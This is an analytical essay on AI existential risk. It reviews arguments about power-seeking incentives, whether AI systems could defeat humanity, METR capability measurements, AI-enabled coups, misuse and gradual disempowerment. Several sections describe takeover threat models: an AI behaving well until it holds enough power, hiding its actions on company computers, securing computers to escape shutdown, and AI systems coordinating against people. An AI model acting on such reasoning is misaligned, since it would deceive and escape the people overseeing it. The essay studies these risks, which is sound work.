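Tarsney reaches a similar view by considering near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected value would be tempted to seek it, unless they could already expect very good results without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. But if future AI systems live among many strong rivals, as people and countries do now, even the most powerful could not hope for anything close to absolute power. We could then predict relatively little about what they would do from the usefulness of power. Tarsney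 thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how often an agent would seek power when it had a small chance of success and a lot to lose by failing. He does not attempt this, because it would require good assumptions about the agent's goals and the risks it would face.

An agent with an absolute prohibition on seizing power would not seize it, whatever the value of p. Tarsney says that someone who knows nothing about an agent's values should consider a built-in attraction to power as likely as a built-in aversion to it. Developers are in a better position because they can train for an aversion, though the training may not produce one.

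### Narrow goals and goals without limit

Most tasks that people assign to AI would give it little reason to take over the world. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or hoards of resources, and acquiring them would delay the delivery.

The formula shows why it matters whether an AI's goals are limited. Suppose an AI wants to prove ten theorems by Friday and has a 95% chance of doing so if it cooperates. If finishing is worth 1 and not finishing is worth 0, cooperation is worth 0.95. A takeover would need more than a 95% chance of success to be worth trying, even if it took no time and success guaranteed the proofs.

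Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible, forever. It expects to prove a million if it cooperates, a billion if it takes over the world, and none if it attempts a takeover and fails. If it values every theorem equally, attempting a takeover has a higher expected value than cooperating whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.1%. People could treat this AI very well and still offer it far less than it could gain by force.

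Limits on the time frame and scale of an AI's goal reduce its incentive to seek power in different ways. If the goal is to prove as many theorems as possible by Friday, it has no limit in scale, but the AI may not be able to seize power soon enough for that to help. If the goal is to keep one building at 20 degrees forever, the AI needs very little, but it has a lasting reason to guard against anyone who might switch it off. Goals with neither limit are the most worrying.

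Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that systems with limited goals may be less inclined towards extreme power-seeking, but add that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments. Giving an AI only narrow tasks would not be enough to make it safe, because its goals may be broader than its tasks. A system that fetches milk when asked may have learned, over many different tasks, the open-ended goal of getting good ratings on every task it ever does.

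### Whether power would be worth its price

Gallow questions whether instrumental convergence holds even for a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that such an agent would be more likely than chance to choose acts that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources in themselves. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act.

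The tendencies can also work against each other. An act that opens up more choices may make the future less predictable. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow tells a reader that he has no idea which tendency would be stronger in the reader's example. Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rational pursuit of a goal does not require an agent to keep that goal.

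Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, whereas a dangerous bid for power would take many steps. They think his brief discussion of longer sequences does not contradict instrumental convergence. To see why the steps matter, suppose a road forks, with one branch leading to a hundred towns and the other to a single town, and each traveller's favourite town is random. A traveller is equally likely to prefer either of any two towns, yet on average 100 of every 101 travellers will take the first branch. Choices can therefore be unbiased between complete plans but very strongly biased about the first step.

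Gallow accepts that Sia would tend to keep more choices open, so much of the disagreement is about how strong this tendency is and whether it amounts to seeking power over people. Bales and colleagues also point out that the assumption of random desires is as doubtful in an argument against instrumental convergence as in an argument for it.

A second dispute is about the downsides of taking over for an AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that disempowering humanity would bring great benefits to a sufficiently superior AI, and that the downsides would be small because it would be easy. Gallow had already warned against this inference. A downside is something an agent does not want, so nobody can know that the downsides for an AI would be small without knowing something about its desires. In the formula, greater ability raises p whatever the agent wants, but we cannot infer from it how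 much the agent would mind what success involved.

Sharadin examines what it means for an act to "promote" a goal and argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts supports Bostrom's conclusion. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his case, an act promotes a goal only in comparison with something else the agent could do. Seizing an extreme amount of resources would therefore have to serve the goal better than seizing a moderate amount, and Sharadin argues that it generally would not. A specialised method may also work better than a general one. For example, an AI that wants to cure a disease might do better to study the disease than to conquer people.

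Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that extreme amounts of power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. This seems right, so Sharadin's argument is most convincing for limited goals. They also say that an AI could use the best method for its goal and also seek power. Drinking water may be the most important way to stay alive, but people who drink water look after their health in other ways too.

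The comparison with drinking water works for quiet forms of power-seeking, such as saving money. It works less well for a takeover because, unlike drinking water, a failed takeover could end the AI's research and everything else it was doing. An agent with a good specialised method would have more to lose, so cooperation would have a higher value in the formula.

### Agents that run on habits

All these arguments assume that an AI is an agent that pursues its goals consistently, but AI systems may not work like that. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it receives, can teach it which actions tend to work in which situations without giving it the goal of getting rewards. Its behaviour might then come from many competing habits, each of which takes over in certain circumstances. Quick, intuitive human decisions seem to work somewhat like this. Such a system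 might seek resources in one setting but not in another, and have no overall aim that would lead it to seek world domination.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a highly capable AI would almost certainly be able to plan. Planning is one of the most flexible ways to solve problems, and a network can learn to do it internally even if its training involves no explicit planning. An AI that plans would notice that power is useful. They add that habits could be dangerous even without planning, because training keeps the habits that work, and some of those may be ways of gaining power.

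An agent's ability to plan doesn't determine its goals, however. Most people use their planning ability on limited projects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, while Thorstad thinks most people would find the idea unappealing. Neither offers evidence about how people would choose, and such evidence would be hard to get.

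Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a misaligned system that ran on habits might pose less risk of a takeover than one that consistently maximised a single goal. But they would not want to build one without understanding it much better. They compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens who could enslave or destroy us are on their way to Earth, when every theory about what they want has turned out to be flawed. The aliens might be peaceful, but nobody would feel safe. Such uncertainty is a strong reason for caution, though it does not make an attack likely. We also choose how to train AI and can study it before we give it any power, which we could not do with the aliens.

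## Whether AI could defeat humanity if it tried

An AI agent with a motive to take power from people may still be unable to do it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, separates ability from motive in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers who would win. By "defeat" he means that the AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us.

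Karnofsky thinks anyone who believes AI would win a conflict with humanity should already be worried, whatever they think AI systems will want. Very few things could end civilisation if they tried, so he would want a good reason to feel safe about building one. This is a fair argument for taking the subject seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, because AI systems could still be very unlikely to try.

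### Superior intelligence and superior numbers

Older accounts of an AI victory rely on superintelligence. Bostrom imagines an AI that can improve itself, break into computer systems, manipulate people, grow rich and invent weapons that no army can match. It also plans well enough never to make an attempt that people could detect and stop. An AI with all these abilities would almost certainly win, so the dispute is mainly about whether anyone will build one.

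Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could also defeat us if there were enough of it. He bases his numbers on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train very powerful AI. He assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036 and can do nearly anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so once training ends, its developer has enough to run a huge number of copies.

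Suppose training an AI system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running each copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so each copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 operations a year. The computation used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies of the AI could run for about a year each. He compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and to more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

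The estimated arrival date, the brain comparisons and the ratio of computing power for training to computing power for running the system all come from 2020 to 2022. Karnofsky notes that a later arrival would mean more copies. By the same reasoning, an earlier arrival would mean fewer, because the developer would have trained the system with less computing power.

A calculation based on today's language models gives a much lower number. These models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's adjustable settings, and running the model takes about two. The computing power used to train a model can therefore run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens and each copy processed ten a second, that would be enough to run about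 285,000 copies for a year.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, uses a similar figure. Its fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, which together do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed.

A few hundred thousand copies is closer to the staff of a very large company than to 5% of the world's workers. But a company could run more copies than this by using many more computers than it used for training. Developers also now do a lot of training by trial and error, which increases the computing power used in training without increasing the amount needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends less on the first few months after training than on how many data centres people build and how much of that capacity AI systems can use for their own purposes.

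### How capable current systems are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's abilities by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, had one of more than five hours. By the same measurements, the best models' time horizons doubled about every three months from 2024 onwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

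AI's ability to do AI research matters most for the route through superintelligence, because systems that speed up their own development could quickly become far more capable. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's study of this inside Anthropic found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

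Outsiders cannot properly check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the pace might instead stay doubled, in which case superintelligence would arrive sooner than it otherwise would, but not within a year.

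A small experiment supports the view that newer models help researchers more, though it covered only one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each researcher one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight.

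Models do worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had improved at designing tests, however, as METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

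Results on ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, as extrapolated from benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

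Companies train models most heavily on work that a computer can check, which explains some of this gap. But defeating humanity would involve many decisions that no computer could check in advance, so results on messy work are probably the better guide. Those results suggest that current public models are a long way from being able to defeat humanity. They are much less reassuring about the next few years, given how fast the other results have changed.

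### What the measurements leave out

METR's explanation of its method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists several limits. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and they take longer than someone who already knows it.

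Unlike these tasks, a takeover would also require an AI system to affect the physical world, through machines or through people who did what it wanted. The system would face opponents who noticed what it was doing and changed their plans, whereas nobody in a programming task is trying to make the programmer fail.

Time horizons are also weak evidence of how well copies of a model work together. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could divide them up. A huge population of copies could solve a vast number of such problems and still be unable to complete a single long project in which each step depended on the last. Karnofsky's arithmetic estimates how much labour would be available, but winning a conflict would require organising it.

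An average success rate is also a poor guide to how a model would do on a particular long plan. If a model with a ten-hour time horizon were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour, it would complete a 100-hour plan only once in 1,024 attempts. But real failures are less evenly spread. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be very reliable at some dangerous tasks and nearly always fail at others that would take a person just as long.

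Doublings of AI's time horizon do not all represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Knowing how long a takeover would take a team of people would therefore not be enough to predict when AI could manage one.

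### Whether people can withhold power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A system may be extremely good at planning and still change nothing if nobody gives it money, authority or control of equipment. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. Meanwhile, people can limit what AI systems are permitted to do, monitor them and build in ways to stop them. A system would also have to prove itself in minor work before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

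Kapoor still doubts that test scores are good evidence of how well models do real work. When MIT Technology Review asked him about METR's 2026 results, he said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

Karnofsky's population figures can obscure the difference between how many copies of an AI are running and what those copies can do. Three hundred million copies that can only answer customers' questions could not act as an army. But a trial period in minor work would not necessarily expose a misaligned system. An agent that knows it is too weak to win a conflict would do better by cooperating than by attempting a takeover, so it has good reason to behave well until it is given a role with more power.

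People may also not want to withhold power from AI systems. Karnofsky expects people to put them in charge of company decisions, robots and perhaps weapons, because doing so will be profitable. AI systems would then hold a great deal of power before any conflict began. The slow spread of technology offers little protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI systems already do a significant share of the work there, and adoption did not take decades.

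A simpler form of the objection is that AI systems have no bodies and people can unplug them. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He suggests that AI systems could get people to act for them through persuasion, deception or threats, and could hide from a company what they were doing on its computers. They would need to secure some computers that people couldn't shut down, and could build up their strength from there. He also thinks that creating only a few AI systems might be even more dangerous, because one that escaped control could copy itself and face little competition for computers.

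Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. We would be right to worry about those people, but they would have their own planet, whereas AI systems would begin the conflict on computers owned by humans. The comparison shows what AI systems might do once they had a safe base, but getting that base may be the hardest part.

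### Rival AI systems and early warnings

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps no single system could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to many AI horror stories, but he says it fails if AI systems have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The relevant comparison is then between the total strength of AI and that of people.

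It's not obvious that AI systems with different goals would coordinate. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants mathematical proofs would each lose nearly everything if the other took over. But they might agree to share control, and Bales describes a possible contract in which a coalition of AI systems takes over and then promotes every member's goals. Whether they could make such a deal depends partly on whether they can trust one another more than they trust humans, and on whether humans have anything to offer them instead.

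Copies of one model may cooperate more easily than different models because they share the same goals. If a few models do most of the world's AI work, there may be much less rivalry than we would expect from the number of systems. But copies with identical goals can still come into conflict. If each copy wants a high score for itself, it may care no more about another copy's score than about ours.

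Bales points out that if a hostile AI used force, people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even weaker systems might narrow the gap enough to make an attack risky for the AI. This balance-of-power argument depends on people having some AI systems they can rely on, which requires at least some success at alignment or control.

Early failures might also give people time to respond. Karnofsky would expect some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. He imagines that AI systems would mostly wait for such a chance, and that the scattered incidents before then would not be serious enough to make the world stop using AI.

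AI systems planning to defeat humanity would give no warning only if nearly all of them waited for a good opportunity. Some might act too early because they misjudged their chances or expected to be replaced before a better opportunity came. If a hundred AI systems each had a 5% chance of acting too early, and chose independently, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would. Copies of the same model would not choose independently, though. If a hundred copies reasoned in the same way, they might all wait, and there would be no warning.

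A failed attempt would help only if people recognised it and changed course before other AI systems learned from the failure.

### Whether AI would prefer trade to force

An AI that could defeat humanity might still do better by leaving us in peace. Its reason for seeking power over people would be to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that both reasons apply only within a middle band of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Below this band, the AI is too weak to control people. Above it, the AI has little reason to control them because it can do everything better than they can and has nothing to fear from them.

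If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through a stage where they are strong enough to control humanity and still need to. Bales adds that this stage may not exist, because any system strong enough to control humanity might already be too strong to need to. An AI could also disempower people for a while and then leave them alone once it no longer needed to control them, especially if its goals were narrow.

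However, people would not necessarily be safe if an AI ignored them. Bales acknowledges that an AI far above the band might change the world dramatically, and that it would have one less reason to avoid harming people if they were of no use to it. Builders kill many of the insects on a site without trying to control them.

Within the band, force may not be the best way for the AI to get what it wants. Countries sometimes go to war for goods that others produce, but they often trade for them instead because war is expensive even for the winner. Trade can also make the other side less likely to attack, since it would lose the benefits of trading. Bales suggests that an AI might likewise pay people for their labour and so face less of a threat from them.

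He cites research finding that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but that having many trading partners can raise it, because each country then depends less on any one partner. This suggests that trade would protect people best if there were only one advanced AI. That implication conflicts with the hope that rival AI systems will keep one another in check, because each rival would give an AI another trading partner.

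People could still lose their power if they traded with AI systems. Critics accuse some international lenders and trade schemes of giving strong countries control over weak ones without a war, and Bales thinks AI systems might gain power over people in a similar way.

### When a much stronger AI would spare people

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. Thompson then weakens humanity's position step by step and works out whether the AI would still have a reason to hold back.

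| Humanity's position | Why the AI might hold back | Best result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft | Punishment would cost it more than trade | It buys the zinc |
| Nobody can punish it, but people can move to a rival AI's territory | People would leave and take their future output with them | It takes only part of what they make |
| People cannot punish it or leave | Taking everything would reduce future output | It taxes them |
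| The AI has only one chance to take anything | People can refuse to make a surplus | It pays them in advance |

A threat to punish theft works only if people would carry it out. They will do so if the theft would hurt them more than punishing it would, so they may tolerate minor thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI might exploit this by taking a little at a time, although a government that saw the pattern could punish the whole series.

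In the third case, the result depends on the AI's patience. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, T what it gets in every period from taxation, and s what it gets in each later period from people it has already robbed. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Thompson shows that the AI will tax people rather than rob them if

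δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. Taxation is the better choice if δ is at least about 0.78. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values permanent taxation at 300 and robbery at 190, so it taxes. An AI with a δ of 0.5 values taxation at 60 and robbery at 110, so it robs people even though they then make much less zinc.

In the last case, the AI has no future income from people to lose, so it would take any surplus it found. People can respond by making only enough zinc for themselves. If the AI is patient enough to wait for delivery, it will pay them in advance to make more; otherwise, it will ignore them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

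A superintelligence would not necessarily be patient, although Thompson expects it to be because it would have no natural lifespan. An AI whose goal ends on Friday has no use for resources it would receive next year, and neither does one that expects a rival to replace it by then. Thompson warns that deliberately building short-sighted AI could therefore backfire. Short-term goals give an AI less reason to seek power over people, but also less reason to spare them if it already has that power.

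Some of the model's better outcomes are still terrible. In the third case, people live permanently under a ruler they did not choose and cannot remove. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these made its slaves more productive. Humanity would survive, but many people would call this an existential catastrophe.

The model also depends on the assumption that people are worth keeping. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by leaving some work to others even if you are better at everything, because your time is more valuable elsewhere. This shows that human work could be useful to a superintelligence, but not that it would be worth more than the land, food and energy people need to stay alive.

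Suppose that in the earlier example the AI could replace people with machines and earn 50 in every later period from the same resources. With a δ of 0.9, robbing and replacing people would be worth 550 to the AI, compared with 300 for taxing them. Greater patience would make replacement even more attractive. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that taxation always yields more than the AI could get after robbing people.

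Thompson suggests that if an AI needed nothing from people but harmed them as a side effect, they could pay it to stop. People would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But an AI that could supply itself with everything it wanted would have little use for the payment, and one that wanted something people owned might be strong enough to take it.

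## Existential catastrophe without misaligned AI

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants may still help the owner seize power from everyone else. Even if nobody attempts that, obedient AI could leave most people with no influence over how society is run, or help draw rival governments into a war that neither wanted. Solving alignment would therefore remove only part of the existential risk from AI, and some alignment work might increase the rest.

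### The trade-off between takeover and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a dilemma about AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AI may seek power for itself, while an aligned one will give the people who control it more power than any ruler has ever had, which they could use to subjugate everyone else. Successful alignment seems to make this kind of misuse possible, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that pursues different goals.

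The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks the danger follows from the meaning of "aligned", since a completely aligned AI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that an AI is always aligned with some particular group and threatens the people outside it. If the group included every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be outside it. Such an AI may be very hard to build, but the idea is not contradictory.

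Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned just well enough not to take over, yet be too unreliable for a dictator to use. Or it might be aligned so poorly that it threatens its owners, yet still carry out a single request for a terrible weapon, which could be enough for a catastrophe.

The risk also depends on whether an AI's goals change when its user's do. Suppose a general has an AI that shares his goals today but will keep those goals if his own change. He can't rely on it for a conspiracy that lasts for years. An AI that adopts his new goals would be much more useful to him. The first AI isn't safe either, because it will become misaligned as soon as the general's goals change.

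The alignment methods in use today could make misuse easier or harder. Companies usually fine-tune chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including criminals. Harmlessness training is meant to prevent misuse, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo it. The Anthropic researchers who developed constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

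Another technique, representation engineering, identifies patterns inside a network that correspond to qualities such as honesty, and can then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

Who can misuse these methods depends on the access each one requires. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, which means persuading it to break its rules. Fine-tuning requires more access, and representation engineering requires the network itself, which only the developer has unless the developer publishes it or someone steals it. The developer's staff and anyone who can give them orders are therefore best placed to misuse a powerful model. For example, a government could force a company to retrain a safe model to serve the government's ends.

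Developers could try to give AI the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman agent with this goal would usually succeed. But such an AI might also resist people who want to correct a mistake in its goals. Many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can stop it and change its goals, but a dictator would want this too. Developers therefore have to decide how much to trust the AI's judgement and how much to trust the people giving it orders.

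Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, to the extent that the techniques work. They call the matter speculative and do not estimate how large the increase is. Their basic point is hard to deny, since nobody can use an AI for a long, complicated crime unless it reliably follows their instructions.

Some safety measures avoid this trade-off. Slowing a race between developers, or requiring outside experts to assess a model before its release, should reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse. Publishing a powerful model is harder to judge. It helps independent researchers study safety and prevents a few companies from monopolizing the technology, but it lets anyone remove the safeguards.

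### Coups with obedient AI

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without many human helpers, even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with personally loyal AI systems, leaving nobody to disobey an illegal order. The leaders of an AI company could build military robots that pass the army's tests but are secretly loyal to the company. Or a few insiders could have sole use of AI that is far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anything available to others.

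Whether the secretly loyal robots are misaligned depends on whose intentions count. By Dung's definition they are aligned, because they do what their designers wanted, though the army that bought them would understandably disagree. For the army, the problem is much like that of a robot that picked up a hidden goal by accident in training, because either robot would behave well in tests and then turn on the army. But evidence that training rarely produces hidden goals by accident would not reassure the army about goals added on purpose.

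Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, setting rules for which orders the systems may follow, and giving several independent parties access to the best models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

A successful coup would be an existential catastrophe only if its effects were permanent and reached far beyond one country. Past dictatorships have ended because rulers died, supporters deserted them or other countries defeated them. Loyal AI could make desertion much less of a threat, and it might keep serving a chosen successor after the dictator's death. It would not by itself protect a dictator from foreign rivals with equally good AI. The argument for existential risk therefore also depends on the new regime gaining a decisive lead over other countries or coming to terms with other dictatorships.

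### Whether alignment work could hasten catastrophe

With a superintelligence's help, someone who wanted to destroy humanity would not need to take control of a government first. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and release a virus that spreads quickly and kills most of the people it infects. An aligned AI might refuse, but Nielsen doubts that every developer will build AI that refuses, because armies and many open-source programmers will not accept limits on what they can ask. Removing the limits can also be cheap. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model to give far more help to someone trying to obtain a pandemic pathogen.

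The underlying worry is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Nielsen explains as the existence of a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet, but mirror bacteria are a possible candidate. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up.

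Some people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attracted more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse. They attacked people with chemical and biological weapons but killed far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

According to Nielsen, the basic problem is the power that AI confers, whether people or the AI itself uses it. He does not deny that AI might escape human control, but he thinks alignment researchers are making advanced AI easier to sell, which speeds up the discovery of dangerous technologies without protecting the world from them. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment because customers want products that follow instructions. They have much less reason to pay for stopping the spread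 of dangerous technology in general.

If a recipe for ruin exists, aligning individual AI systems will not be enough to keep us safe. It is much harder to show that alignment work does more harm than good. That would require knowing how much the work speeds up AI, how much it reduces the risk of takeover, and how much aligned AI would help defenders, and Nielsen estimates none of these. If researchers who worry about catastrophe stopped working on alignment, companies would presumably still do the alignment work they needed to sell their products, so the research most likely to disappear would be the part with no commercial value.

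Nielsen takes most seriously the objection that society would adapt, as it has to most technologies. Governments could control laboratory equipment, companies could screen orders for genetic material, and AI could help with both. He replies that AI may improve too quickly for institutions to keep up, and that nothing guarantees defence will be as easy as attack. He discussed this at length with an acquaintance he respects, who thought a recipe for ruin extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong.

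### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without a coup, a war or a plague. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to function, and that AI will remove this need.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make things that workers want because workers have money to spend. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most people will lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so citizens have some leverage, for example by threatening a general strike. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI officials could ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues already can to an extent.

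The argument about culture is less obvious. In the past, a society whose ideas made its members unable to feed or defend themselves did not last long. If AI fed and defended its members, a society could hold such ideas indefinitely. AI would also produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might replace some of their friends.

These losses can reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, laws determine who owns the wealth, and culture affects which laws people will accept. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who refuse to replace people with AI will eventually lose out to those who do.

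Suppose two companies are the same size. One has people review its AI's decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other leaves everything to AI and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the first company will have only about a fifth of their combined business. Human review then covers a much smaller share of the economy, even though nobody made the first company's managers give it up. A government could require every company to keep human review, but its country might then fall behind others.

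*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is pessimistic about international agreements to prevent this. If countries cannot agree to pause the development of AI, they will find it even harder to agree not to use it, because then every company and individual would have a reason to cheat.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent the loss

An AI that really served someone's interests would presumably warn them that they were losing power and help them keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, applies this idea to each part of society. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers and receive the income from them. Their AI systems could invest the money, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would also influence culture by choosing what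 to buy and watch. Presidents and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were leading, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal.

The critic concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. Scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved can be coherent, but the critic guesses that they are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

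This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. It is a weaker objection to the claim of existential risk, because a permanent oligarchy that owned everything could also destroy most of humanity's potential. In that case, gradual disempowerment would have much the same result as a coup, without anyone planning it.

Kulveit replied under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that owning property is useful only while a state protects it. People who lived on dividends or benefits would depend on the state even more than people do today, and the state would no longer need them. Income can also belong to someone in name only. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected money for medieval kings, but the King no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit also thinks money controls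 culture less than the critic supposes, because culture shapes what people want to buy. People with very little money already influence some of the richest people through anonymous social media accounts.

A reader objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the kings who gave up power peacefully knew what could happen if they refused. By that analogy, AI systems would take some countries by force and the rest would then surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover.

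The same reader thought persuasion might have played a smaller part. French aristocrats read Voltaire because he was far wittier than anyone who defended them, and AI writers might similarly persuade people to give up power. But if AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want humans to stay in charge will be able to use it too.

Much of the disagreement is about whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit expects it to serve the government as an institution, so that officials end up only approving its recommendations. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the state to resist that. The critic asks why officials who saw that they were losing power would not change the AI's goals. They would want to, but officials today often fail to change the direction of a large institution even when all its staff are human.

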